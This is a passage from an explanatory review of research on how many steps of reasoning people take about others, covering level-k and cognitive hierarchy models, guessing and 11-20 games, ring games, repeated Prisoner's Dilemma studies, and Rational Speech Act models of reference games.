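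| Economists and game theory students | 146 | 11% | 17% | 10% | 8% | 55% |

The "level 0" column contains everyone the model could not put in a cluster, including people who thought hard in some other way. The column for the cluster near the equilibrium includes guesses of 5 or more, so it counts many readers who had worked out the equilibrium but then guessed higher. Only about 13% of newspaper readers picked the equilibrium itself.

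Students in the same university course played either in class, with five minutes to decide, or at home, with up to a week. Four times as many reached level 3 at home as in class. The samples are small, but the difference suggests that a level measured in five minutes is not a fixed property of the person.

### The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

A level-k player believes that everyone else is exactly one level lower, which is a strange assumption when people in the group reason at different levels. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) offers an alternative, the cognitive hierarchy, in which a player expects a mixture of all the lower levels.

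Both models start by fixing what level-0 players do, usually by giving every option the same probability. Let f(h) be the true share of players at level h, and g_k(h) the share that a level-k player believes to be at level h. The models differ only in this belief:

- Level-k: g_k(k − 1) = 1
- Cognitive hierarchy: g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)] for every h below k, and 0 for all other levels

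The player then chooses a best response. In a two-player game, if u(a, b) is the payoff from choosing a when the other player chooses b, and P_h(b) is the probability that a level-h player chooses b, a level-k player picks the a that maximizes

E_k(a) = Σ_b u(a, b) · [g_k(0)P_0(b) + … + g_k(k − 1)P_(k−1)(b)]

In the cognitive hierarchy model, players correctly judge the relative numbers of people who reason fewer steps than they do, but assume that no one else reasons as many steps or more. Camerer and colleagues justify this assumption with evidence that people overrate their own skill relative to others'.

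They also need a formula for f. Each extra step takes more working memory, so they assume that each level is rarer, relative to the one below, than that one was to its own predecessor. If the ratio f(k)/f(k − 1) equals τ/k, the result is a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

whose single parameter, τ, is the average level in the population.

If τ is 1.5, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 13% at level 3. A level-2 player in the guessing game assumes everyone else is at level 0 or 1. The shares of those levels are in the ratio 1 to 1.5, so the player gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The player therefore expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7.

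| Level | Share of players | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy | Guess in the level-k model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 13% | 23.9 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 5% | 22.8 | 9.9 |

The two columns of guesses soon diverge. Level-k guesses fall toward 0, while cognitive hierarchy guesses settle just above 22 because those players take into account that some people guess at random. The average guess in this population is 33.5, and two-thirds of that is 22.3, so the deepest thinkers are also very nearly right. Beyond about level 3, another step of reasoning gains a player almost nothing.

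The peaks in the newspaper data favour the level-k model on one point. Readers' guesses clustered at 22, which is what that model predicts for level-2 players. Camerer and colleagues estimate τ at 3 for the same readers, so their model predicts that a level-2 player would guess 25. They chose τ to match the average guess, which a model can do while putting the peaks in the wrong place.

A different game favours the cognitive hierarchy over the level-k model. Twelve players decide at the same time whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. Those who enter earn money if there is room for all who did, and nothing otherwise, while staying out pays a smaller sure amount. In experiments, the number who enter rises smoothly with the room available, although the players cannot communicate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that this looked "like magic". The level-k model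 predicts a different pattern. A level-1 player expects half of the others to enter, and so enters only if there is room for more than half. A level-2 player expects all the others to behave like this and does the opposite, entering small markets and avoiding large ones. A level-3 player reverses this again.

The cognitive hierarchy model explains how a group can end up close to equilibrium in a market-entry game even if most of its members have barely thought about each other. A level-2 player expects a few level-0 players to enter even the smallest market, so he stays out of it and enters a slightly larger one, where they leave some room. These choices fill the gaps left by the lower levels. Camerer and colleagues estimate an average level of only 0.73 in this game.

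### The figure of 1.5 and the range behind it

Camerer and colleagues recommend 1.5 as a general-purpose value for τ, and researchers often quote it as the number of steps people think ahead. Behind it is a wide range of estimates. In 24 samples of people playing guessing games, τ ran from 0 to 4.9, with a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. (The paper's introduction gives 1.61 as the median, but the individual estimates show that it is the mean.)

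The estimates vary partly because different groups played. The estimate was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for people in their eighties, 1.6 for American high-school students, 2.8 for portfolio managers, 3.0 for students at Caltech, a highly selective science university, and 3.7 for game theorists. For about half of the samples, the margin of error includes 1.5.

The estimate also depends on the game. The highest figure, 4.9, came from 14 people playing for higher stakes in a version where the equilibrium was 72. Each additional level of reasoning changes the guess only slightly in that version, so a small change in the average guess produces a large change in τ. In two versions where the multiplier was above 1 and the equilibrium was 200, the estimates were 0.1 and 0. Players in those versions had trouble seeing that they should pick very large numbers, although they learned quickly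 when they played again.

For 60 other games, with quite different structures, the median estimate was 1.55, and the middle half lay between 0.98 and 2.21. Five estimates were 4 or higher, including one of 15.9, and a few were 0. In three of the games with an estimate of 0, many players chose the equilibrium option, which no level of the model ever reaches, so the model fit best when it treated everyone as choosing at random. Those three zeros therefore do not mean that people failed to think.

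So 1.5 is a fair first guess for an unfamiliar game, and Camerer and colleagues show that it is useful. They estimated τ from four of their five sets of games and used it to predict choices in the fifth. Whichever set they left out, the predictions had a smaller average squared error than those of Nash equilibrium, though only slightly smaller for the market game. The 1.5 figure is much less reliable as a guide to what a given person can do.

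A level-k player attributes only k − 1 layers of belief to others, so a τ of 1.5 does not mean that people nest beliefs one and a half deep. At that value, about 44% of players are at level 2 or higher, and only they attribute any beliefs to others. Only 19% reach level 3, which requires attributing two layers. Even the more cautious results from story tests are higher, with unaided adults often managing two orders.

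### Games that separate the levels more clearly

In the guessing game, players have to multiply by two-thirds repeatedly and may disagree about where to start. *The 11-20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) removed most of the arithmetic. Two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 shekels and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 shekels extra.

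A level-0 player naturally asks for 20, the most one can get without thinking about the other player. A level-1 player undercuts this by asking for 19, a level-2 player asks for 18, and a level-3 player asks for 17. Level-1 players also ask for 19 if they expect level-0 players to choose at random. Each amount then has a one in ten chance of being chosen, so the bonus for undercutting adds 2 shekels on average to any request below 20. Asking for 19 therefore earns 21 on average, while asking for 18 or 20 earns 20.

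Almost all players showed at most three levels of reasoning. Arad and Rubinstein expected the game to give something like an upper limit on depth of reasoning, because each further step is so easy to take. People did not reason more deeply in another version that made the starting point more attractive.

Another approach is to build a game in which one step of reasoning about the opponent changes the best choice. Camerer and colleagues describe one from a 2001 experiment by Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta. Player A has four options, one of which is best whatever player B does. B chooses between left and right. If A chooses at random, right pays B 53 on average and left pays 46. If A takes the best option, left pays B 66 and right pays 31. In the experiment, 92% of A players took their best option, but 36% of B players chose right, as if they had not considered what A would do.

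A betting game in the same paper, like story tests, requires reasoning about what someone else knows. The game has four equally likely states, A, B, C and D. If both players agree to bet, Red wins 32 from Blue in state A, loses 28 in B, wins 20 in C and loses 16 in D. Red learns only whether the state is in the pair A and B or the pair C and D. Blue can recognise A and D but cannot tell B from C.

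Blue will refuse to bet in state A. So when Red knows that the state is A or B, Red can only lose by offering to bet, because Blue will accept only in B. When Blue is unsure between B and C, Blue should work out that Red won't bet in B, which leaves only C, where Blue loses. When Red is unsure between C and D, Red should follow this reasoning and refuse too. Two players who both reasoned to the end would never bet with each other, but most players did bet in the first round of an experiment by Sovik.

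| Player and what they know | Steps of reasoning about the other player needed to refuse | Share who bet |
|---|---|---|
| Blue: the state is A | 0 | 0% |
| Red: A or B | 1 | 77% |
| Blue: B or C | 2 | 83% |
| Red: C or D | 3 | 53% |

Everyone refused a certain loss, but about three-quarters failed at the first step that involved the other player's point of view. Each of the three bets they should have refused looks slightly favourable to a level-1 player, who ignores what the opponent knows. With τ at 1.5, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts that the share of players who bet will rise from 46% to 72% to 89% as the number of steps increases. The observed share was lowest where the most steps were needed, so depth of reasoning cannot be the only thing that mattered.

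### Why a choice does not settle the level

The level that a researcher assigns to a player depends on what the researcher assumes a level-0 player does. When the target is half the average, a guess of 25 is level 1 if the player started from 50. But a player may also reach 25 in two steps, by first noticing that no number above 50 can win, and then that no number above 25 can win if everyone else has noticed this too.

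Nagel could test whether players started from 50 or 100 by changing the multiplier. With a multiplier of one-half, the two are indistinguishable, because starting from 100 gives 50, 25 and 12.5, the same numbers that starting from 50 gives one step earlier. With two-thirds, starting from 100 gives 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6, which did not match the peaks in her data. With four-thirds, a player who starts from 100 stays there at every step. The results from these last two versions are evidence that most players started from 50, though they don't show where any particular player started.

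The level assigned to a guess can depend on the model used and on what players are assumed to believe about level-0 players. For example, a guess of 26.7 fits a level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy model with τ at 1.5. In the level-k model, it fits either a level-2 player who thinks that level-0 players average 60 or a level-1 player who thinks they average 40. Under the bands used in the first experiments, it has no level because it falls in the gap between 25 and 30.

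Some guesses also have little to do with reasoning about other people. Camerer and colleagues had pairs play the two-thirds game. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best choice whatever the other person does. Yet 24 community college students averaged 54, and even at Caltech, where 0 was the most common choice, the average was 22. The players who chose numbers above 0 had not worked out how the prize depended on the numbers. Some players in larger groups must have had the same trouble, and the method counts them as reasoning shallowly about other people.

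Ordinary mistakes have a similar effect. People may choose better options more often than worse ones without always choosing the best. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) describes experiments designed to separate this kind of noise from limited depth of reasoning, which found significant evidence of both in some games. In a model that leaves out noise, these mistakes can only be explained as differences in level.

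Finally, two people can make the same choice but expect different things of their opponents. Gill and Rosokha point out that in a repeated game in which players can cooperate or cheat, one person may always cheat because she thinks others choose at random (a level 1 belief), and another because she thinks they will always cheat too (level 2). A guess above 0 can also come from someone who has worked out the equilibrium, like the newspaper readers who did so and then picked a higher number.

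Researchers can ask players what they expect others to do, but asking may change how the players reason. Camerer and colleagues report that players sometimes take more thinking steps when they have to state their beliefs, apparently because this makes them think harder. Asking for a comment seems to affect play less. In the *Expansión* contest, entries with an explanation averaged 25.2 and those without one averaged 25.5.

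## Whether people stop from inability or by choice

Someone who guesses 22 in the guessing game looks like a level-2 player, but the guess doesn't show why she stopped there. A third step of reasoning may be too hard for her. She may be capable of it but think a small prize isn't worth the effort. Or she may understand the whole game and expect everyone else to stop at level 1, in which case 22 is her best guess.

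These causes predict different behaviour when something about the game changes.

| Change | If another step is too hard | If it is not worth the effort | If she expects others to stop at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own stakes rise | No change | Deeper play | No change |
| Her opponents' stakes rise | No change | No change | Deeper play, if she expects them to think harder |
| She faces someone cleverer | No change | No change | Deeper play |
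| Someone explains the game to her alone | Deeper play | Deeper play | No change |

Some newspaper readers worked out that the equilibrium was 0 and then guessed higher, so at least some people stop because of what they expect others to do. But few readers described every step of their reasoning, and the comments of those who did can't show how common this is.

### The cost and value of another step

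Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, bring ability, effort and expectations together in one model, which a journal published in 2016. Let c(k) be what step k costs a player in mental effort, and v(k) what the step is worth to her. She continues as long as the next step is worth its cost, so her limit is the smallest k for which

c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k + 1) > v(k + 1)

The effort another step takes depends on the player's ability at that type of game, and the step's value depends only on the payoffs. She looks only one step ahead because she can't know what she would learn from steps she hasn't taken. If the fourth step is hard and every later one is easy, she will either stop after three or take all the remaining steps. That would explain why Nagel and colleagues found no newspaper reader who stopped at exactly four steps.

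For some of their calculations, Alaoui and Penta set the value of a step equal to the most a player could gain by changing her current choice. If u(a, b) is her payoff when she chooses a and her opponent chooses b, and a_(k−1) is her choice after k − 1 steps, then

v(k) = the largest value of u(a, b) − u(a_(k−1), b) over all a and b

How deeply she plays also depends on how deeply she thinks her opponent can reason:

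level of play = the smaller of (her own limit) and (her opponent's supposed limit + 1)

A player who can take five steps of reasoning but thinks her opponent can take only two will play at level 3. She plays at her own limit against someone she thinks is cleverer, because she can't work out what a deeper thinker would do.

The formula assumes that she thinks her opponent judges her ability correctly. If she believes that he can take three steps but that he thinks she stops at one, she expects him to play at level 2, so she plays at level 3 instead of level 4.

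Levin and Zhang (2022), in *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium*, object that players in such models never treat an opponent as an equal. In Alaoui and Penta's model, a player who thinks her opponent is as capable as she is still acts as if he stopped reasoning one step earlier. Levin and Zhang propose a player who believes she faces a naive opponent with probability λ and someone exactly like herself with probability 1 − λ. When λ is 1, she plays at level 1, and when λ is 0, the result is Nash equilibrium.

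They applied this model to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or let the payoffs grow. The best-fitting λ was highest when students played each other, lower when a student played a chess player, and lowest when chess players played each other, as one would expect if people adjust to their opponents. On data from a repeated guessing game, however, simple versions of both this model and the level-k model predicted play poorly, and Nash equilibrium did much worse.

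### Higher stakes and different opponents

To test their model, Alaoui and Penta had 120 students in Barcelona play a version of the 11–20 game. Unlike in the original game, two players who asked for the same amount each got 10 extra tokens. This makes 11 the best response to 11, so the chain of best responses ends there instead of going back up to 20.

The bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other player was either 20 tokens, worth €1, or 80 tokens, worth €4. By the formula for v(k), a player who is thinking of asking for 20 tokens could gain at most 18 by changing her mind when the bonus is 20, and at most 78 when it is 80. The larger bonus doesn't change the best responses, so it shouldn't make the steps any harder.

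The researchers also divided the students into two groups. In half of the sessions, they separated maths and science students from humanities students. In the others, they gave everyone a test of logic and strategy and told them whether they had scored high or low. The "high group" here means the maths and science students and the high scorers, and the "low group" means the rest. Students knew which group their opponent came from. In one condition, they played against a number that someone in the other group had chosen for a game within that group. Nobody learned the outcome of any game until the end.

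| Group | Opponent | Average request, bonus of 20 | Average request, bonus of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| High | Low | 17.7 | 17.1 |
| High | Low, playing against low | 18.0 | 16.9 |
| Low | Low | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Low | High | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| Low | High, playing against high | 16.9 | 15.5 |

A lower request means deeper reasoning. The larger bonus lowered the average request in every row, by half a step to 1.4 steps, and all six differences were statistically significant. So at least some students were not at a fixed limit. But a $4 bonus made no difference in Wilson and colleagues' story test, where participants may have been willing to try but lacked a method.

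The effect of the opponent was smaller. With the low bonus, the high group reasoned less deeply against the low group than against its own members. This difference was significant when the low-group opponent had been playing someone else from the low group, but only marginally significant otherwise. With the high bonus, the difference mostly disappeared. Alaoui and Penta take this to mean that the high group expected the low group to think just as hard when enough money was at stake. The low group played much the same against everyone, as the model predicts for people who are already at their own limit.

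The low group's requests were lower throughout, which is surprising because it would make them the deeper thinkers. Choosing at random would give an average of 15.5, so careless choices may have pulled their averages down. Careless choices can't explain the whole effect of the bonus, though, because the most common choices also moved, in most conditions from 19 and 18 to 18 and 17.

Alaoui and Penta use the same idea to explain an experiment by Goeree and Holt. Two players each claim an amount from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower claim, and whoever claimed more pays the other a penalty. The equilibrium is 180 whatever the penalty. About 80% of players claimed close to 180 when the penalty was 180, and about 80% claimed close to 300 when it was 5. The first step is worth 358 with the large penalty and 8 with the small one, according to the formula for v(k).

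But players could produce this result without changing how deeply they reason. A level-1 player who expects random claims would claim about 290 with the small penalty and 180 with the large one.

### Teaching one player the game

In the Barcelona experiment, the bonus rose for both players at once, so students may have thought harder themselves or expected their opponents to. In *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2017) used two methods to separate these effects.

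One was a tutorial on how perfectly rational players would end up at 11, given to 80 of the students, who then played again against people who had not had it. Students who had stopped early only because of what they expected of others had no reason to change their requests. The low group's requests fell by an average of 1.9 against the high group and by 0.85 against other members of the low group. The high group's requests fell by 0.7 against one another but did not change significantly against the low group. So students' own understanding seems to have limited them when they faced people they considered at least as capable as themselves.

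In a second experiment, 60 new students played without any labels, and the tutorial made no significant difference. The students apparently assumed that they understood the game better than a typical opponent, and played according to how deeply they expected that opponent to reason. This result makes it less likely that the tutorial simply pushed everyone toward lower numbers. Understanding the game did not always lead people to the equilibrium, since only about half of the students in the first experiment asked for 11 when both players had had the tutorial.

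The other method raised only one player's bonus. The opponent's number came from a game in which both players had the low bonus, so the student had no reason to think her opponent was reacting to her higher bonus. Among the 60 students without labels, this lowered requests slightly, though the effect fell just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.054). Raising the opponent's bonus as well lowered requests by a further 0.55 (p = 0.023). Students therefore took account of their opponents' incentives to think hard, and probably also thought harder when their own bonus rose.

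### Ring games

In a ring game, each player's payoff depends on her own choice and that of one neighbour, whose payoff depends on the next neighbour's choice, and so on around the ring. One player has an option that is best whatever anyone else does. If researchers change which option that is, players further along the ring should respond only if they reason far enough to work out how the change affects them. Researchers can therefore infer how many steps a player reasons from the changes she responds to, without assuming how a level-0 player behaves.

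Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality*, found that 93% of participants were rational, meaning that they chose the best option given what they expected. The share who were also rational about others fell with each layer:

- 71% believed that others were rational.
- 44% also believed that others believed this.
- 22% went at least one layer further.

In a ring game, 71% of participants attributed at least one layer of belief to others, compared with the 44% that the cognitive hierarchy model implies at an average level of 1.5. For at least two layers, the figures were 44% and 19%. The layout of the game may help people reason more deeply, because it makes clear whose choice depends on whose.

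A player who stops at the first layer may be unable to think about what others believe, or she may be able to but doubt that they are rational. Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016), in *Bounded Reasoning*, show how choices can reveal the difference. In their two-player example, Ann has one option that is best whatever Bob does. It is option a in the first game and option c in the second. Bob's payoffs are the same in both games:

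| Bob's choice | Ann chooses a | Ann chooses b | Ann chooses c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| b | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| c | 0 | 16 | 16 |

If Bob is sure that Ann is rational, he chooses *a* in the first game and *b* in the second. If he doesn't think about how she decides, he has no reason to expect her to behave differently in the two games, so he makes the same choice in both.

Now suppose Bob thinks there is an 80% chance that Ann is rational and a 20% chance that she picks whichever option could pay her lucky number, 6, which is c in the first game and b in the second. He still does best with a in the first game. In the second, b would earn him 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 2 = 14.8 on average, while c earns 16 for certain. So Bob chooses a and then c, which shows that he has thought about how Ann chooses but isn't sure that she is rational.

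Friedenberg and colleagues applied this reasoning to Kneeland's data. They found that 12% of participants reached one level of reasoning about methods of play, 22% reached two, 28% three and 38% at least four. At the first level, a player only has a method of her own. Of the participants who had seemed to stop at one or two levels of rationality, 47% could reason further about how others would decide. Of those who reached at least four levels of reasoning about methods, 54% reached fewer levels when assuming that others were rational.

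The researchers did not get the same pattern when they simulated players who simply made mistakes. But they count any systematic way of responding to payoffs as a method, including picking a lucky number. Alaoui and Penta point out that this is a broader ability than working out a chain of best responses. Some of the 38% may be able to imagine that others have reasons, but not to follow those reasons through four steps.

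*Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?* tests this more directly with ring games in which players move in turn and need one extra step of reasoning to choose correctly. More than half of the players at levels 2 and 3 could not take that step. Those players also differed from the rest on a separate test of cognitive ability. Inability therefore seems to explain roughly half of the shallow play in ring games, and doubt about other players seems to explain much of the rest.

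The difference matters outside the laboratory. Friedenberg and colleagues give the example of two executives who are making an important business decision and can think as hard as they like. If effort were the only limit on their reasoning, high stakes would remove it. But if the executives have seen each other make foolish decisions, each may still doubt that the other is rational.

### The same person in different games

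If people had a fixed depth of reasoning, someone who reasoned deeply in one game should do so in another. *On the persistence of strategic sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) tested this with two families of games and found no correlation between a person's estimated levels in the two. Knowing which of two people had the higher level in one family did not help predict which would have the higher level in the other. Levels were fairly consistent within one family but not within the other, and direct tests of strategic reasoning generally did not predict people's levels.

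This result rules out using a person's level in one game as a general score, but it doesn't show that ability itself varies so much. A person may be equally capable in both games but expect different things of her opponents. The games may also differ in how hard each step is. Alaoui and Penta compare the 11–20 game with chess, where even a large prize might not make someone reason through more steps because each step takes so much more effort.

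The estimates may also be wrong. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) argue that the choice of game can distort the order of rationality researchers identify so much that the result is invalid. They designed a new class of ring games to avoid this problem and compared the same people's results in these and in standard games.

Gill and Rosokha cite work by Hyndman and colleagues, who asked players in several one-shot games what they expected of their opponents. The players whose level of belief stayed the same in every game were at level 1. Those whose level changed from game to game tended to have higher levels.

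### Levels of reasoning in repeated games

Gill and Rosokha's study, whose latest version appeared in October 2026, is unusual because it classifies people by their choices and beliefs together. At Purdue University, 394 students each played 25 repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games against changing opponents. In each round, both players chose to cooperate or defect. Two defectors each earned 25 points, while a lone defector earned 50 and the other player 12. Two cooperators each earned 32, 40 or 48 points, depending on the group. After every round there was a 75% chance of another, so games lasted four rounds on average.

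In a single round, defecting is best whatever the other player does, so players at every level from 1 up would defect. Only a plan for the whole game can reveal how deeply a player reasons, so the students chose one of ten strategies before each game. These included always defecting, always cooperating and tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. In the first and last games, the students also estimated what share of the others would choose each strategy, and they earned more for accurate estimates. In the first game, the researchers asked for these estimates only after the students had chosen a strategy, so that the question couldn't affect the choice.

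Gill and Rosokha assumed that a level-0 player picks each of the ten strategies with equal probability, a level-1 player best responds to level 0, and a level-2 player best responds to level 1. Few people fit level 1 or level 2 exactly, so the researchers allowed some error in both beliefs and choices, measured as the share of the possible payoff lost. Almost nobody would be classified if the tolerance were too small, and most people would fit both levels if it were too large, so they chose the tolerance that put the most students in exactly one level. That tolerance was about 11% in the first game and 12% in the last.

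| Game | Level 1 only | Level 2 only | Fits both | Fits neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.7% | 20.1% | 34.5% | 30.7% |
| Twenty-fifth | 7.6% | 32.7% | 25.6% | 34.1% |

They then assigned the students who fitted both levels to whichever their beliefs matched more closely. This gave 41.6% at level 1 and 27.7% at level 2 in the first game, and 28.9% at level 1 and 37.1% at level 2 in the last. With either method, the share at level 2 rose with experience. Among students who fitted exactly one level, the probability of being at level 2 was 22 percentage points higher in the last game than in the first.

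Students who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of visual patterns were about 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2 than at level 1. Six earlier studies that Gill and Rosokha cite also linked cognitive ability to higher levels, but Georganas and colleagues mostly found no effect. More able students did not gain more from experience than others. Personality mattered little, although more anxious students were somewhat more likely to be at level 2.

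Under the broader classification, deeper reasoning did not always make students more suspicious. When cooperation paid 32, level-2 students in the first game expected 56% of others to always defect, and 84% of these students chose to always defect themselves. When it paid 48, no level-2 students chose a strategy that started by defecting, and 36% chose to always cooperate. Students who fitted neither level were slightly more pessimistic when cooperation paid more, so some of them had probably not thought much about the payoffs.

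Students may have shifted toward level 2 without reasoning more deeply. By the last game, they had watched 24 opponents play, so they could have learned what to expect without working it out from the others' point of view. Gill and Rosokha also left out levels above 2, which they considered implausible with so many strategies to compare. Anyone who reasoned further would have been counted at one of the two levels or at neither, so the study can't show how deep the deepest players went.

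### What an average level measures

In Alaoui and Penta's model, people play one level above what they expect from their opponents, or the highest level they can reach if that is lower. Two groups can therefore have the same average level for different reasons. Suppose everyone in one group can take four steps of reasoning but expects the others to stop at level 1, while everyone in another group can take only two steps and thinks the others can take more. Both groups play at level 2. If they then face opponents they expect to play at level 3, the first group moves up to level 4 and the second stays at level 2.

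We can't tell these groups apart from a figure such as 1.5. It estimates how deeply people played, and someone who played at level 2 may have been able to reach level 3. But some people can't go deeper even if they try, as both the tutorial and the ring games showed. The figure is most useful for predicting how similar people will play a similar game, for similar stakes and against opponents they regard in the same way. In a different game, even the ranking of who reasons most deeply may change.

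## Depth of reasoning in conversation and cooperative play

The speaker and listener in a conversation both want the listener to understand, so they do best when their reasoning fits together, whereas players in a guessing game gain by staying one step ahead of each other. Researchers study conversation with reference games, in which a speaker uses a word to pick out one of several objects and a listener tries to choose the object she means. Both win if he chooses correctly.

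### The Rational Speech Act equations

One such game has three faces: one with a moustache, one with glasses and a moustache, and one with a hat and glasses. The speaker can say only "moustache", "glasses" or "hat". "Hat" fits one face, while each of the other words fits two.

The Rational Speech Act model starts with a literal listener, L₀, and then alternates between a speaker, S, and a listener, L. For a face o, a word w and a round t, the equations are

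L₀(o | w) ∝ l(o, w) · P(o)

S_t(w | o) ∝ exp(α · [log L_(t−1)(o | w) − C(w)])

L_t(o | w) ∝ S_t(w | o) · P(o)

l(o, w) is 1 if the word is true of the face and 0 if it isn't. P(o) is the probability, before the speaker says anything, that she means that face, and C(w) is the penalty for saying the word. The rationality parameter, α, sets how strongly she prefers words that work well. ∝ means "proportional to", so the values must be scaled to add up to 1.

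Suppose all faces are equally likely, words cost nothing and α is 1. The speaker then chooses each word in proportion to the chance that it leads the listener to the right face. If she says "glasses", the listener reasons as follows:

- The literal listener gives each face with glasses a probability of 0.50.
- In the first round, a speaker who means the face with the hat knows that "hat" always works and "glasses" works half the time, so she says "glasses" one time in three. If she means the face with glasses and a moustache, both words work half the time, so she says "glasses" one time in two. The listener therefore gives that face a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.60.
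- In the second round, the speaker expects this. She now says "glasses" 64% of the time for the face with glasses and a moustache and 29% of the time for the face with the hat, which raises the listener's probability to 0.69.

In papers on this model, "depth" means the number of rounds. Each round adds two mental states, so after five rounds the listener would attribute ten.

### How well people do

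Vogel, Goméz Emilsson and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Reason Pragmatically with Cognitive Limitations*, gave this problem to 180 people online. Some saw faces, and others saw boats, pizzas or snowmen with the same pattern of features. Each person heard one word and made one choice. The table compares their choices with the model's predictions when α is 1.

| Word | Correct face | Literal listener | One round | Two rounds | People |
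|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hat" | Hat and glasses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| "Moustache" | Moustache only | 50% | 67% | 74% | 77% |
| "Glasses" | Glasses and moustache | 50% | 60% | 69% | 52% |

People did better on "moustache" than one round of reasoning predicts, and worse on "glasses". With only about 60 people per word, neither difference is large enough to rule out one round. Two rounds fit "moustache" well but predict far too many correct answers for "glasses".

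"Moustache" is easier because a listener can solve it without assuming that the speaker is trying to be helpful. He only has to imagine a literal speaker, who picks at random among the words that are true of the face she means. She would always say "moustache" for the face with just a moustache, but only half the time for the face that also has glasses. Imagining her doesn't help with "glasses", because she would say it equally often for both faces that have them. To solve "glasses", he has to realise that a speaker who meant the face with the hat would have preferred to say "hat".

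### The best-fitting depth depends on the model

*A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* compares two models with these data. The standard model fits best after one round, with α at 0.9, and its predictions correlate with people's choices at 0.98. The other model, in which the speaker also tends to choose words she uses often in general, fits best after five rounds, with α at 1.2 and a correlation of 0.97. The two fitted listeners make very similar predictions.

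If the number of rounds measured human reasoning, one model would imply that people attribute two mental states and the other that they attribute ten. The story tests make ten very unlikely. In the variant, when α is 1, the predictions settle immediately, so every depth fits the data equally well.

Even within the standard model, making the speaker more rational can have nearly the same effect as adding a round of reasoning. When the word is "glasses", one round with α at 2 gives the correct face a probability of 0.71, slightly more than two rounds with α at 1. The predictions for "moustache" differ more, at 0.67 for one round with α at 2 and 0.74 for two rounds with α at 1. An experiment could therefore separate the two explanations, but it would need several kinds of problem and many participants.

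A correlation of 0.98 is also less impressive than it sounds, because most of the nine combinations of word and face are easy to predict. People rarely choose a face that the word doesn't fit. If nearly all the wrong answers went to the other face that did fit, even the literal listener has a correlation of about 0.93 with people's choices. A listener who imagines a literal speaker reaches about 0.99, at least as high as the standard model.

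Frank, Emilsson and colleagues had modelled the same data in *Rational Speech Act models of pragmatic reasoning in reference games* (2018), also with equally likely faces and no word costs. As in the later comparison, predictions improved over the first few rounds of reasoning and then got worse. Under the standard model, this pattern is evidence against very deep reasoning, but the variant shows that the point at which predictions start to worsen can move.

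The Rational Speech Act model became influential partly because of an even higher correlation, 0.99, which Frank and Goodman reported in 2012 for people who bet on which object a speaker meant. According to *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* (Duff, Mayn and Demberg, 2026), only one in twelve of the situations in that study required the harder kind of inference. In the others, either the word fitted a single object or the prediction depended only on which object stood out most. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues ran new experiments of this kind in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (2021). A model of a literal listener who took account of which objects stood out did as well as the full model. Speakers chose informative words, but listeners rarely used that information.

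### Differences between listeners

In *Reasoning in Reference Games*, Franke and Degen (2016) had each person play 66 rounds, enough to estimate how that person reasoned. The objects were robots and monsters with hats or scarves, and the harder problems had the same structure as "glasses" above. The 51 listeners in the analysis chose correctly 77% of the time on the easier problems and 57% on the harder ones, close to the figures for the faces.

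A model in which every listener reasons about an informative speaker, and every speaker about a literal listener, matched the average choices with a correlation of 0.997. But few individual listeners behaved like the average. Some guessed on both kinds of problem, some solved only the easier ones, and some solved both. Even when Franke and Degen let the single-type model include 5% of other types, the listeners' data favoured a mixture of types by more than 30 billion to one.

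Mayn and Demberg repeated the listener's task with 254 people, using plain coloured shapes because the original pictures had biased some answers. They found three groups similar to the original ones, though in different proportions.

| How the listener interprets a word | Franke and Degen | Mayn and Demberg |
|---|---|---|
| Takes it literally | 30% | 34% |
| Imagines a literal speaker | 56% | 26% |
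| Imagines a speaker who chooses informative words | 14% | 40% |

Speakers were more alike than listeners. Franke and Degen estimated that 84% of speakers chose the word that would work best with a literal listener, 12% chose any true word, and 4% reasoned further. So most speakers, and the largest group of listeners, used first-order reasoning, which means they considered a partner who doesn't reason about anyone. The standard model's pragmatic listener reasons at second order, and even in the larger study most people didn't behave like that listener.

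The reasons for stopping early seem as mixed here as in competitive games. Mayn and Demberg found that people who scored higher on tests of social understanding did better in the reference game, but so did people who scored higher on logic problems with no social content. They found no evidence that working memory mattered.

Duff and colleagues argue that people start with an easy strategy and try a harder one only when it fails. Their computer model of a player first looks for any object that fits the word. If two objects fit, it can look for one that no other available word would fit, and then for one that no other word would pick out uniquely. In an experiment they planned in advance, people who kept searching longer for a solution got more answers right, as the model predicted, although some of its exact predictions were wrong. This supports the view that many listeners stop because another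 step takes effort.

The last of these strategies solves the "glasses" problem, but a person could apply it as a rule about pictures without thinking about the speaker. Correct answers in a reference game are therefore weak evidence that people are reasoning about nested beliefs. Mayn and Demberg raised this concern in an earlier paper, *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning*.

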